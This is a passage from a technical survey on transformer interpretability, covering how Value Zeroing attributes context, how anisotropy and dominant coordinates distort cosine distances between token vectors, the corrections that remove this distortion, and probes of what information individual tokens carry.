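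In BERT, the first cues supplied the most context to the masked pronoun, mainly from the middle layers on. In GPT-2, a decoder, the last cues supplied the most. The pattern held when the researchers removed last names and replaced first names with "he" or "she", so it was not due to names. The researchers also replaced the cues' value vectors with ones from a version of the text with the opposite gender, and the effects on the predictions mostly followed the same order.

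Amirzadeh and colleagues conclude that encoders and decoders prioritise different cues. This is hard to generalise from one model of each kind, and the GPT-2 result has two simpler explanations. First, the last cue is also the nearest, and we have seen that the effect of a typo in a decoder fades with distance. Second, "He" can attend to "actor" and "Ron", but "Ron" cannot attend to "He", so by the later layers the vector for "He" may contain gender information from every cue before it. Value Zeroing attributes the information entirely to the token that passes it on, even if it came from another token.

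Making the last cue ambiguous, for example by replacing "He" with "They", could separate these explanations. If the ambiguous cue still supplied much of the context in GPT-2, it would probably be passing on information from the earlier cues, or its position would matter more than its meaning.

### Value Zeroing in speech models

Speech offers an unusually clean test. French speakers pronounce "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) the same way, so a system that transcribes speech has to use other words, such as "le" or "les", to choose the spelling. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings with this kind of ambiguity. They zeroed the value vectors for all of a word's time steps at once, because a spoken word covered 19 of the model's time steps on average.

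In a trained 24-layer speech encoder, the cue supplied the most context at layers 10, 12 and 15. In the same model with random weights, its score was low at every layer. The high scores must therefore come from training, not from the architecture or the cue's position in the sentence.

*Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) used Value Zeroing on a 7-billion-parameter decoder that transcribes English speech and then translates the transcript. The decoder can still attend to the speech while translating, but the speech tokens supplied only 2.3% of the context on average. To check this, the researchers replaced part of the transcript with unrelated words. Translation quality fell almost as fast as when the model had no access to the speech, so the low score was a good guide to the model's behaviour.

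They then trained another version of the model on data that included faulty transcripts. The share for speech rose to only 5.1%, but the translations now got just slightly worse when 30% of the transcript's words were wrong. A token group with a small share of the score can therefore matter a great deal. The model may also use the speech mainly when the transcript doesn't make sense, which an average over ordinary sentences would not show.

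## How do anisotropy and dominant dimensions distort the distance, and what corrects them?

In most transformers, the vectors of all tokens share a large component, which makes the angles between them small. This component is larger for some kinds of token than for others, so context can change two tokens' vectors by the same amount and still produce very different cosine distances. The distortion is fairly mild in BERT but can be severe in recent decoders.

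### How similar are unrelated tokens?

Ethayarajh measures anisotropy as the mean cosine similarity between randomly sampled words from different sentences. This mean would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. In BERT, it also tended to rise with depth but was much higher at layer 11 than at layer 12.

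In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) made the same measurement with 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens. The table gives the mean similarities for four models, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates per vector.

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
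| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| XLNet | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Many recent decoders have even higher values. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 decoders on sentences in ten languages, each at the layer where its representations of different languages seemed to overlap most. The mean similarity ranged from 0.86 in the smallest BLOOM model to 0.99 in several others, including Qwen3-8B.

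Models trained on code are also anisotropic. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that, even at the least anisotropic layer, random token pairs had a mean similarity of 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder. The *TOKDRIFT* experiment found that two spellings of the same name had similar vectors in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder. If random pairs in those layers already average 0.84 or more, a high similarity between two spellings is weak evidence that the model represents them as one name.

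However, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the vectors of the last tokens of different prompts had a mean similarity of only about 0.2 in two recent models, a Llama and a Mistral, though about 0.8 in a Pythia model. David and colleagues found an angle of 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, which is a similarity of 0.82. They compared the same marker in every prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. So a model has no single level of anisotropy, and a baseline should come from the same layer and the same kind of token as the distances it is used to interpret.

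### How a shared part shrinks the distance

To see what anisotropy does to per-token change, we can split a token's vector before and after an edit into a shared part m and a token-specific part:

a = m + s

b = m + s′

We assume that s and s′ have equal lengths and are both at right angles to m. Then a · b = |m|² + s · s′, and a and b both have the squared length |m|² + |s|². The cosine distance is therefore

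1 − (|m|² + s · s′) / (|m|² + |s|²) = (|s|² − s · s′) / (|m|² + |s|²)

The shared part cancels in the numerator of the cosine distance but stays in the denominator, so a large shared part makes the distance small. Suppose a token's vector changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The shared part is (10, 0, 0), and the specific part turns by 90 degrees, but the distance is only 1/101, or 0.0099. If the shared part were ten times shorter, the vector would change from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), and the distance would be 1/2. Removing the shared part gives a distance of 1 in both cases.

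The formula also shows how to undo the effect. Let c be the cosine similarity between s and s′, and let A be the mean similarity between unrelated tokens. If the specific parts of unrelated tokens are at right angles on average, then A = |m|² / (|m|² + |s|²), and the distance becomes

cosine distance = (1 − c) × (1 − A)

The first factor is the change in the specific part, which is what we want to measure. The second is the mean distance between unrelated tokens. Using Timkey and van Schijndel's figures for GPT-2, we get a mean distance of 0.54 at layer 8 and 0.115 at layer 12, so the same change in the specific part would produce a cosine distance almost five times smaller at layer 12. With a mean similarity of 0.99, as in Qwen3-8B, the cosine distance would be a hundred times smaller than with no shared part.

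We can check the formula for A against the figures for StarEncoder. If all vectors have the same length, A is the squared ratio of the average vector's length to their shared length. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports a "mean-norm ratio" of 0.97 to 0.99 across StarEncoder's layers, which we take to be this ratio before squaring. Squaring it gives 0.94 to 0.98, the same range as the measured similarities.

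Dividing a distance by 1 − A recovers 1 − c, the distance between the vectors' specific parts. Ethayarajh instead subtracts A from similarities, which leaves c × (1 − A). This correctly gives zero when c is zero, but it still depends on the anisotropy, so the results aren't comparable across layers. Two vectors with identical specific parts would get a corrected similarity of 0.115 at GPT-2's last layer and 0.54 at layer 8.

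### A few coordinates produce most of the similarity

The shared part could be spread over all 768 coordinates or concentrated in a few. To find out, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v into one term per coordinate:

cosine similarity = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

They averaged each term over their random pairs. In layer 11, a single coordinate contributed 88% of the mean similarity in BERT and 99.6% in XLNet. In Word2Vec's older word vectors, which do not depend on context, the largest contribution was 3%. When they removed the five largest contributors, the mean similarity fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four transformers.

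But a coordinate can contribute a lot to the average similarity without affecting which pairs are similar. A coordinate with the same value in every vector would raise all similarities by about the same amount. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinate that contributed most, recomputed the similarity of every pair, and calculated how much of the variance in the original similarities the new ones explained.

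| BERT layer | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mean similarity from one coordinate | 54% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 88% | 69% |
| Variance explained after removing it | 0.894 | 0.514 | 0.343 | 0.219 | 0.046 | 0.213 |

At layer 11, 767 of the 768 coordinates together explain less than 5% of the variance, so ranking token pairs by similarity at that layer would mostly rank them by the one remaining coordinate.

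Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the dominant dimensions matter to the model. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the similarity and its influence on the predictions was milder in BERT. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing BERT's outlier dimensions damaged the model, so a dimension's dominance in the similarity doesn't show whether the model relies on it.

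Holmström and colleagues found a similar mismatch in recent decoders. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, two directions account for 98% of the variance in the token vectors, but probes that used only those two directions did no better than chance at identifying which of the ten languages a token came from. Probes that used the remaining directions were 96% to 99% accurate.

The concentration isn't always this strong. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), after mean subtraction, the largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five for about 19%. But *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer it examines has a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times as large as the median.

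### What carries over to one token before and after an edit?

Timkey and van Schijndel compared random pairs of tokens, not one token with itself, and this makes a big difference. For a per-token change, it helps to split the distance instead of the similarity. Let â and b̂ be the two vectors divided by their lengths. Since the squared straight-line distance between unit vectors is twice the cosine distance,

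cosine distance = ½ Σᵢ (âᵢ − b̂ᵢ)²

When (10, 1, 0) changes to (10, 0, 1), all of the cosine similarity between the two vectors comes from the dominant first coordinate. The distance comes entirely from the other two coordinates, but the first makes it smaller by lengthening both vectors.

The 0.046 for BERT's layer 11 therefore doesn't mean that one coordinate determines 95% of a per-token change. A random pair may contain a full stop and a noun, whose dominant coordinates can differ considerably. The same token in two versions of a sentence will probably have similar values in those coordinates, which fits the finding that normalising the vectors first made little difference to Value Zeroing.

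The shared part of a representation shrinks the cosine distance, which can bias comparisons between kinds of token. Suppose a noun has a shared part of length 10 and a full stop has one of length 30. Both have specific parts of length 5, and an edit turns each specific part by 37 degrees, so the cosine between its old and new directions is 0.8. The noun's distance is (25 − 20)/125 = 0.04, and the full stop's is (25 − 20)/925 = 0.0054. The noun appears to change more than seven times as much, although the specific parts changed equally.

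Full stops are a realistic example. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the highest-variance coordinate in each layer and found that full stops and tokens in the first position often had values far from those of other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had a mean similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

An edit can also change the dominant coordinate. If the noun's shared part fell from 10 to 5 and its specific part stayed the same, the distance would be 0.051, more than the 0.04 from turning everything else by 37 degrees. This could happen when an edit moves a word into or out of first position. In GPT-2, swapping clauses would move one word out and another in, unless a special marker already occupies the first position, as it does in BERT. Splitting the distance by coordinate would only partly expose the problem. Even if the noun's shared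 part were all in one coordinate, that coordinate would account for only about a third of the distance, because dividing by the vector's shorter length also raises all the other values. A better check is to remove the dominant coordinate and measure again, which gives a distance of zero for the noun.

### First tokens and full stops as attention sinks

In many decoders, a few tokens called attention sinks receive a large share of the attention from many heads, regardless of what the tokens mean. The first token is usually a sink, and delimiters such as full stops can be too. Sinks often have massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates.

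Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models:

1. In one or two early layers, the feed-forward network adds extreme values to a few coordinates of a few tokens. It does this when a token's vector lines up with a particular direction.
2. The residual connection carries the values through the middle layers, whose own additions to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
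3. In the last few layers, the network adds values of the opposite sign, which cancel them.

In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear at layer 2 of 32 and disappear at layer 31. In Qwen3-8B, they appear at layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also reports that cosine similarity rises sharply at the second layer of every Llama model tested, then falls.

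The ratios between the extreme coordinates are almost fixed, so the affected vectors all point in nearly the same direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the first token's direction after this step as almost independent of the input. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that, from layer 2 onwards in a Llama-based speech recogniser, sinks later in the input also point in nearly the same direction as the first token.

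*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) shows massive activations at "Summer" and the first full stop in the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." If we changed "Summer" to "Autumn", we would expect the first token's cosine distance to be close to zero in the middle layers, even though the word is different.

If a sink has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and a specific part of length 30, an edit that turns the specific part by 90 degrees produces a cosine distance of only 900/1,000,900, or 0.0009. This corresponds to an angle of 2.4 degrees, which is smaller than the effect of a typo ten tokens away in David and colleagues' experiment.

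A near-zero distance at a sink is accurate in one respect, because the next step receives nearly the same input before and after the edit. Current decoders normalise each vector before attention and before the feed-forward network, and this divides the specific part by the vector's large length. But the specific part stays in the running sum and could matter again when the last layers cancel the extreme values, so a sink's distance in the middle layers is poor evidence of what its vector might still contain.

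Averages over a whole sentence have the same problem. If one of 30 tokens has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate, the average vector has at least 33 there, provided the other values aren't negative. If the other tokens' vectors have length 30 and point in unrelated directions, together they add a vector of length only about 5 to the average. Any two such averages would point in almost the same direction, so it's best to leave sinks out of sentence averages and report their changes separately.

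### Frequent words

Word frequency can also bias comparisons between tokens. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that outlier dimensions track how frequent a token is. It also cites *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), which found that outlier dimensions in the last layer raise the predicted scores of frequent tokens by a constant amount. This would be a useful default when the next token is uncertain, which makes the dominant dimensions less likely to be merely an accident of training.

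If frequent words such as "and" and "the" have larger values in the dominant coordinates, their cosine distances will be too small compared with those of rare words. But *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that frequent tokens have shorter starting vectors. This has the opposite effect, because the same addition turns a short vector more than a long one. The difference in length should matter mainly in decoders, since BERT rescales its vectors after every addition.

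Bernas and colleagues also tracked the starting vectors through training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. In the encoder EuroBERT, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger one. The relationship between frequency and geometry differs between models even at the input, so we can't predict which way frequency will bias a comparison of token representations at a later layer.

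The remedy is to compare words of similar frequency. In the clause-swap experiment, this means comparing "and" with words such as "the" and "of", not with the average of all other words.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

One explanation for anisotropy is that rare tokens cause it. During training, a model lowers the probability of every token that doesn't come next, and rare tokens almost never do. The updates therefore push their vectors in a consistent direction, and the whole set of representations drifts away from the origin.

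Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that rare tokens cannot fully explain anisotropy. They measured models that read characters or bytes, which have few or no rare tokens, and found substantial anisotropy in at least one layer of each. In three speech models, every layer had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Most of the vision transformers they tested were also anisotropic in some layers, but most of the convolutional networks, which do not use attention, were not.

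One proposed cause of anisotropy is sharp attention, where a token gives nearly all its attention weight to a few others. Softmax produces sharp weights only if the scores are far apart, which requires large dot products between queries and keys. In an untrained BERT layer, adding the same vector to every input made attention sharper. While a BERT-like model trained, its average query and average key drifted in the same direction or in opposite directions as attention grew sharper.

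The alignment of the average query with the average key can't sharpen attention by itself. It adds the same number to every score, which doesn't change the softmax output. The average query affects attention only through its product with the differences between keys, which shifts every token's attention toward the same few others. We think this links the drift to attention sinks, though Godey and colleagues do not describe it this way.

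Calling anisotropy inherent to transformers still seems too strong. One vision transformer in the study, MiT, had almost no anisotropy, and another, ViT, had little in any layer. An earlier version of the work, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), concluded only that anisotropy "may be" an inherent property of attention. Machina and Mercer replied in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) that the large Pythia language models are a counterexample. The similarity of 0.8 reported for a Pythia model does not necessarily contradict them, because that study left out the last layer, and Machina and Mercer attribute the low anisotropy to the model's final normalisation step.

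Sun and colleagues add evidence that designers can avoid massive activations, the most extreme form of dominant dimensions. They suppressed these activations by changing where or how a model normalises its vectors, without making the model worse at predicting text.

Anisotropy doesn't necessarily harm a model. Holmström and colleagues found that Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most anisotropic families on their measures and also the best at transferring what they had learned in English to other languages. The shared part's effect on cosine distance depends only on its size, not on what causes it or whether the model benefits from it.

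### Four corrections

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four ways to correct the vectors. To measure how much an edit changes a token's vector, a researcher would apply the same correction to the vectors from before and after the edit, then compute the cosine distance between them.

- **Mean subtraction:** subtract the average vector over a corpus, μ, from each vector.
- **Standardisation:** subtract μ, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, σ. The new value is z = (x − μ)/σ.
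- **Removal of top components:** subtract μ, then delete the directions with the most variance (seven of them in this test).
- **Rank correlation:** replace each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector, then correlate the ranks.

They tested each method by measuring how well the corrected similarities agreed with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. They averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences.

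| Correction | Result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Large gains in most models | Little help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardisation | Best overall | No consistent gain in BERT's early layers |
| Removal of top components | Usually effective | Poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Rank correlation | Gains in every layer of every model | Often smaller gains than the two methods above it |

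Mean subtraction failed where the dominant coordinates varied a lot between tokens, because it sets their average to zero but leaves their variance unchanged. It can even make a comparison between kinds of token worse. In the example of the noun and the full stop, if most tokens resemble the noun, the corpus mean has a length of about 10. Subtracting it removes the noun's whole shared part but only reduces the full stop's from 30 to 20. The noun's distance becomes 5/25 = 0.2 and the full stop's becomes 5/425 = 0.012, so their ratio rises from 7 to 17.

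Using a separate mean for each kind of token would solve this. Subtracting the average full-stop vector from full stops and the average noun vector from nouns gives 0.2 in both cases. Rare words may have too few examples to estimate a mean, but a researcher could group them by part of speech and frequency.

Standardisation reduces the weight of a dominant coordinate even if its value varies between tokens. If 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 and the rest have 0, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 100. The value of 1,000 becomes 9.9, and its square, 99, is small compared with the sum of the other coordinates' squares, which is about 767 if their values are typical. But standardisation treats each coordinate separately. If the dominant direction were spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, they would all have similar standard deviations, and dividing by them would leave the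 direction's share of the variance unchanged.

Another criticism is that standardised vectors are too hard to tell apart. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that, after standardisation, cosine similarities in high dimensions concentrate near zero. This is a problem for a search engine ranking thousands of unrelated documents, but it matters much less when comparing a token before and after a small edit, because the two vectors are still close together. The concentration even helps with this comparison, since it keeps the distance between unrelated tokens close to 1 at every layer.

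Removing top components handles a direction that is spread over many coordinates, but the researcher has to choose how many to remove. For RoBERTa's last layer, removing one worked better than removing seven. For GPT-2's last layer, no number gave a significant improvement. Bernas and colleagues cite evidence that grammatical structure can occupy prominent directions, so removing these could also hide the effect under study, such as the effect of a change in word order. In Qwen3-8B, however, removing the top two components would lose almost no information about language.

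Rank correlation needs no corpus, and a single extreme value can't dominate it. But it ignores large changes that don't alter the order. If (100, 3, 2, 1) becomes (50, 3, 2, 1), the ranks stay the same and the measured change is zero. Small changes to coordinates with nearly equal values can also change many ranks. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* finds, across 19 text encoders, that rank-based measures and measures related to Manhattan distance beat cosine on the encoders where a few coordinates dominate. This agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' result for ALTI in RoBERTa.

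All of these tests compare different words or texts. We found none that evaluates the corrections on one token before and after an edit. Until there is one, we would use standardisation by default, since it performed best in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. We would also check whether using a separate mean for each kind of token changes the ranking of tokens.

### How much could this change the clause-swap result?

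Mohebbi and colleagues used plain cosine distance, so a small shared part in the representations of "and" and "but" could have made these words seem to change more than others. The shared part multiplies the distances of ordinary words by about 1 − A, while a conjunction with no shared part would have its distance multiplied by 1. This difference could therefore exaggerate the contrast by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − A).

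In BERT, the mean similarity is highest at layer 11, at 0.51, so the factor is at most about 2. At layer 9, where the clause-swap classifier was most accurate, it is 1.6. These figures assume that the lower-case BERT has similar values and that the edit leaves the shared part unchanged. If "nearly no change" in the other words means that the conjunction changed several times as much as they did, a difference in the size of the shared part can't explain the gap. New neighbours remain the more serious alternative explanation.

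The same argument is much weaker for recent models. With a mean similarity of 0.99, the limit is a factor of 100, so if someone repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B with uncorrected vectors, the geometry alone could produce even a fifty-fold difference between two kinds of token.

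## Do the tokens that change most hold the most recoverable information?

The evidence only partly supports a link between how much a token's vectors change and how much information can be recovered from them. The vectors of function words such as "the" and "of" vary more between sentences than those of most other words. In several decoders, the preceding text is also easier to reconstruct from the vectors of determiners and punctuation marks than from those of nouns. But in deeper layers of BERT, a word's vectors vary more between sentences, while its neighbours become harder to identify from them. We found no study that measures both change and recoverable information at the same tokens.

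### Which words vary most between sentences?

Ethayarajh measured how strongly a word's vector depends on its sentence with self-similarity, the mean cosine similarity between the word's vectors in different sentences. If a word appears in n sentences and has the vectors h₁ to hₙ at some layer, then

self-similarity = Σ cos(hⱼ, hₖ) / (n² − n), summed over all j and k with j ≠ k

A word with the same vector in every sentence has a self-similarity of 1. One minus the self-similarity is the mean cosine distance between the word's vectors when the whole context changes.

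Ethayarajh took sentences from a sentence-similarity benchmark and left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts. He tested BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. In all three, average self-similarity fell with depth. Very common words (stopwords) had some of the lowest scores at every layer. In ELMo, the lowest were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to".

This surprised him, because these words don't have many meanings. He concluded that a word's vector varies mainly because the word appears in varied contexts. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which reports experiments on Llama 3.2-1B, proposes another reason as a hypothesis. Frequent or vague words contribute little information of their own, so the model may need to add more context to their vectors.

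If Ethayarajh is right, low self-similarity reflects the corpus as much as the model. If a word appears in only five sentences, all five may describe dogs, while "the" appears in sentences about everything. Editing one sentence removes this difference, because the edit is the same for every token in the sentence. So we can't tell from the low self-similarity of "the" whether its vector will change direction more than that of "questioned" when "lawyer" becomes "lawyers".

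Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurement with and without the five coordinates that contributed most to the similarity. With all coordinates included, two occurrences of the same word in GPT-2 or XLNet looked no more alike than two random tokens. When those five were removed, self-similarity was consistently high at every layer of all four models they tested. They infer that the last layer still contains information about the word's identity.

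The reported averages cover all words, so we can't tell whether stopwords still have the lowest scores after the correction. The ranking could well change, because the dominant coordinates in GPT-2 take distinctive values in the first position. If a word opens half of its sentences, about half of the pairs of its occurrences compare a first token with a later one, which would lower the word's self-similarity even if the rest of the context had no effect.

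### Rebuilding the preceding text from one token

Self-similarity shows that a word's vector varies, but not what the vector reveals about the sentence. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested this in decoders by trying to reconstruct the text before a token from that token alone:

1. Run a text through the model and save one token's vectors at every layer.
2. Combine them into a single vector with learned weights, and pass the result through a small two-layer network.
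3. Give the output, e(i), to a second copy of the model, which tries to reproduce the text before token i.
4. Train the weights, the small network and the copy to make the real text more probable.

A token's score is the remaining loss, so a lower score means a better reconstruction:

C(i) = −log P( w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | e(i) )

Razzhigaev and colleagues trained the system on simple stories, textbooks and code, then scored the tokens in random Wikipedia passages. In every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average loss, while nouns had some of the highest. The researchers suggest that the models may use seemingly unimportant words to collect the meaning of the text so far.

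We think a simpler explanation is that a decoder computes each vector to predict the next token. The token after "the" is often a noun, and the token after a full stop begins a new sentence. Both depend heavily on what the text is about. The token after "judge" may well be a comma or "of", which depends much less on the topic. The vector for "the" would then contain a lot of context even if the model did not use determiners specifically to store it.

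### Could the decoder or the token's position explain the result?

The formula sums the loss over all the preceding text, so a token with 50 tokens before it will tend to score higher than one with five. Razzhigaev and colleagues also mention perplexity, which averages over tokens, but a longer text is still harder to fit into one vector. They describe no control for position.

In "The lawyer questioned the judge.", each determiner comes just before its noun, so it has one fewer token to reconstruct than the noun does. This gives determiners an advantage in a short sentence, but the advantage almost disappears 100 tokens into an article. The full stop is at a disadvantage because it has more tokens to reconstruct than any other token in its sentence, so position can't explain why punctuation does so well.

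The trained decoder is a more serious concern, and Razzhigaev and colleagues list its architecture, training data and optimisation among their limitations. If "the" makes up 5% of the training tokens and "judge" 0.01%, the decoder trains on 500 times as many vectors for "the". The lower loss for "the" could result from this extra training rather than from more information in its vectors. Training the decoder on equal numbers of examples for each word would test this, as would comparing determiners with the most common nouns.

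The copy of the model also knows English and can guess some of the text without any help from the token. A fairer score would subtract what it can guess:

information gained = log P( text | e(i) ) − log P( text )

Suppose the loss for the text before "the" falls from 80 to 60 when the copy receives the token's vector, and the loss for the text before "judge" falls from 100 to 75. "The" has the lower final loss, but "judge" provided more information because its vector reduced the loss by 25 rather than 20. The difference between final loss and reduction in loss matters most when comparing individual tokens. Averages over many long passages should be less affected, since the texts before determiners and before nouns are nearly the same.

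Razzhigaev and colleagues provide a second kind of evidence by deleting words and punctuation from test questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama 3 8B scored 43.0% with the full text, 41.9% without punctuation, 41.5% without articles and 36.5% without stopwords. When GPT-4o removed only the words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary, the score was 40.3%.

But text without these words is unlike the model's training text, which could lower its score even if the deleted tokens had stored nothing. The results for articles also vary. On BABILong, a test with facts scattered through a long text, removing articles lowered the score of Llama 3.2 3B by 3.4 percentage points but barely changed that of Llama 3 8B, which scored 38.9% without them and 38.8% with them.

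### What BERT's vectors reveal about their own word and its neighbours

Brunner and colleagues also found a difference between function words and content words when they measured how strongly each vector responds to its own input. From layer 4 onwards, most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept a larger share from their own input than determiners, prepositions and conjunctions did. Function-word vectors therefore respond relatively more to context, but a probe may not be able to read information from that response.

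Their test of token identity also shows that a vector can move a long way without losing information. With a trained linear map, they could still identify most tokens at the last layer, where random guessing would recover 1.7%. Without the map, matching each vector to the closest starting vector worked well up to layer 4, then got steadily worse. The later layers moved the vectors away from their starting points, but a single map could largely undo this for all tokens.

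Brunner and colleagues trained the same kind of map to identify a token's neighbours, up to three places away on either side. It was much less accurate for neighbours than for the token itself, and its accuracy fell with depth. Ethayarajh found that self-similarity in BERT also falls with depth. So later-layer vectors depend more on context, as measured by cosine distance, but neighbouring tokens are harder to identify from them.

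One explanation is that the later layers replace the identity of neighbouring words with more abstract information about them. Another is that the dominant dimensions cause the fall in self-similarity, which would fit the consistently high values that Timkey and van Schijndel found when they excluded those dimensions.

Klafka and Ettinger provide some support for the first explanation. Their probes could predict whether the subject of a five-word sentence was singular or plural, and whether it was animate, from BERT's last-layer representation of any of the other four words, including both determiners. Accuracy was always high and often nearly perfect. For identifying the subject noun itself from 30 candidates, accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%. Control probes trained on word vectors that don't depend on context did no better than chance except at the target word, so the information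 at the other words must have come from context.

They also lengthened the sentences, for example to "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", and the pattern stayed much the same. In GPT, probes could still recover the subject's features from the later words, the last of which, "judge", comes nine words after "lawyer". In David and colleagues' experiment on Llama, the angle produced by a typo fell to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The models and the edits differ, but the comparison suggests that information can remain easy to read at tokens that turn only slightly.

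GPT's results for animacy also suggest that the token that changes most may not hold the most recoverable information. Replacing "turtle" with "car" changes the token itself, so we would expect the largest cosine distance at the noun. But at GPT's last layer, probes identify the subject's animacy less accurately from the subject noun than from the verb and the object. Vectors at the last layer mainly serve to predict the next token, which may explain why they contain relatively little information about their own words.

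### Why accuracy and distance can give different rankings

Even if a larger change in a vector's direction always meant more information, the relationship might not show up in probe accuracy. Suppose an edit moves a token's vector by a distance δ in a fixed direction, and other differences between sentences add normally distributed variation along that direction, with standard deviation σ. The best linear probe then has accuracy Φ(δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the vectors keep the same length, the cosine distance is proportional to δ², so it can keep growing after accuracy is already close to 1.

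| Shift, δ/σ | Probe accuracy | Cosine distance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 75% | 1 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 9 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 35 |

Between the last two rows, cosine distance quadruples but accuracy rises by only 2.3 percentage points. When probes succeed at nearly every token, as they do for grammatical number in BERT, the tokens have nearly equal accuracy, but their cosine distances could still differ greatly.

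Cosine can also fail to predict accuracy when there is no ceiling effect. Nastase and Merlo tested the average of a sentence's token vectors, the vector of the classification marker, and the vector of one random token. The random token was close to the average by cosine in all four of their models. In Electra, however, it scored much lower than the average on tasks about word forms, syntax and meaning, while the marker did about as well as the average despite being nearly perpendicular to it.

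Part of the reason could be simple geometry. If a sentence has n tokens with vectors of equal length and a cosine similarity of A between any two of them, the similarity between each token and their average is

√( A + (1 − A)/n )

For 20 tokens with A = 0.5, this similarity is 0.72, even if the tokens have nothing in common beyond the shared part. A high similarity with the average therefore doesn't mean that one token contains most of the information in the average.

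The ranking also depended on the task. When Nastase and Merlo tested whether a system could recognise a sentence's sequence of phrases, a random token from BERT or Electra worked even better than the marker. Since the amount of information that can be recovered from a token depends on the task, there is no single amount to compare with its cosine distance.

### Has anyone compared them token by token?

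Razzhigaev and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they measured change differently. They fitted a linear map from each layer's vectors to the next layer's and recorded how far each token's vector was from the map's prediction. They averaged this error over the layers and correlated it with the reconstruction loss for the same tokens. The correlation was positive in all 13 models, ranging from 0.05 in Llama 3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B. So tokens that changed more predictably from layer to layer tended to allow better reconstruction, although the error explains at most 31% of the variance in reconstruction loss.

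Word frequency could also produce some of this correlation. A linear map that minimises total squared error fits common tokens best, and the reconstruction system was trained most often on those same tokens. The measure also tracks a token across the layers of one run, while per-token change compares two runs at one layer.

*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) compares geometry with classifier accuracy, but for whole word classes. It tracks which tokens are closest to one another in documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. In two decoders, the neighbours of function words had changed the most by the middle layers, while in two encoders, function words kept more of their original neighbours than other words did.

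Vallisa and colleagues say this is because "the" can attend to its noun immediately in an encoder, while a decoder has to process the noun first. This can't be the whole explanation, because a decoder's causal mask prevents the vector for "the" from ever receiving information from the noun after it. The vector could still change as the model predicts which noun is coming.

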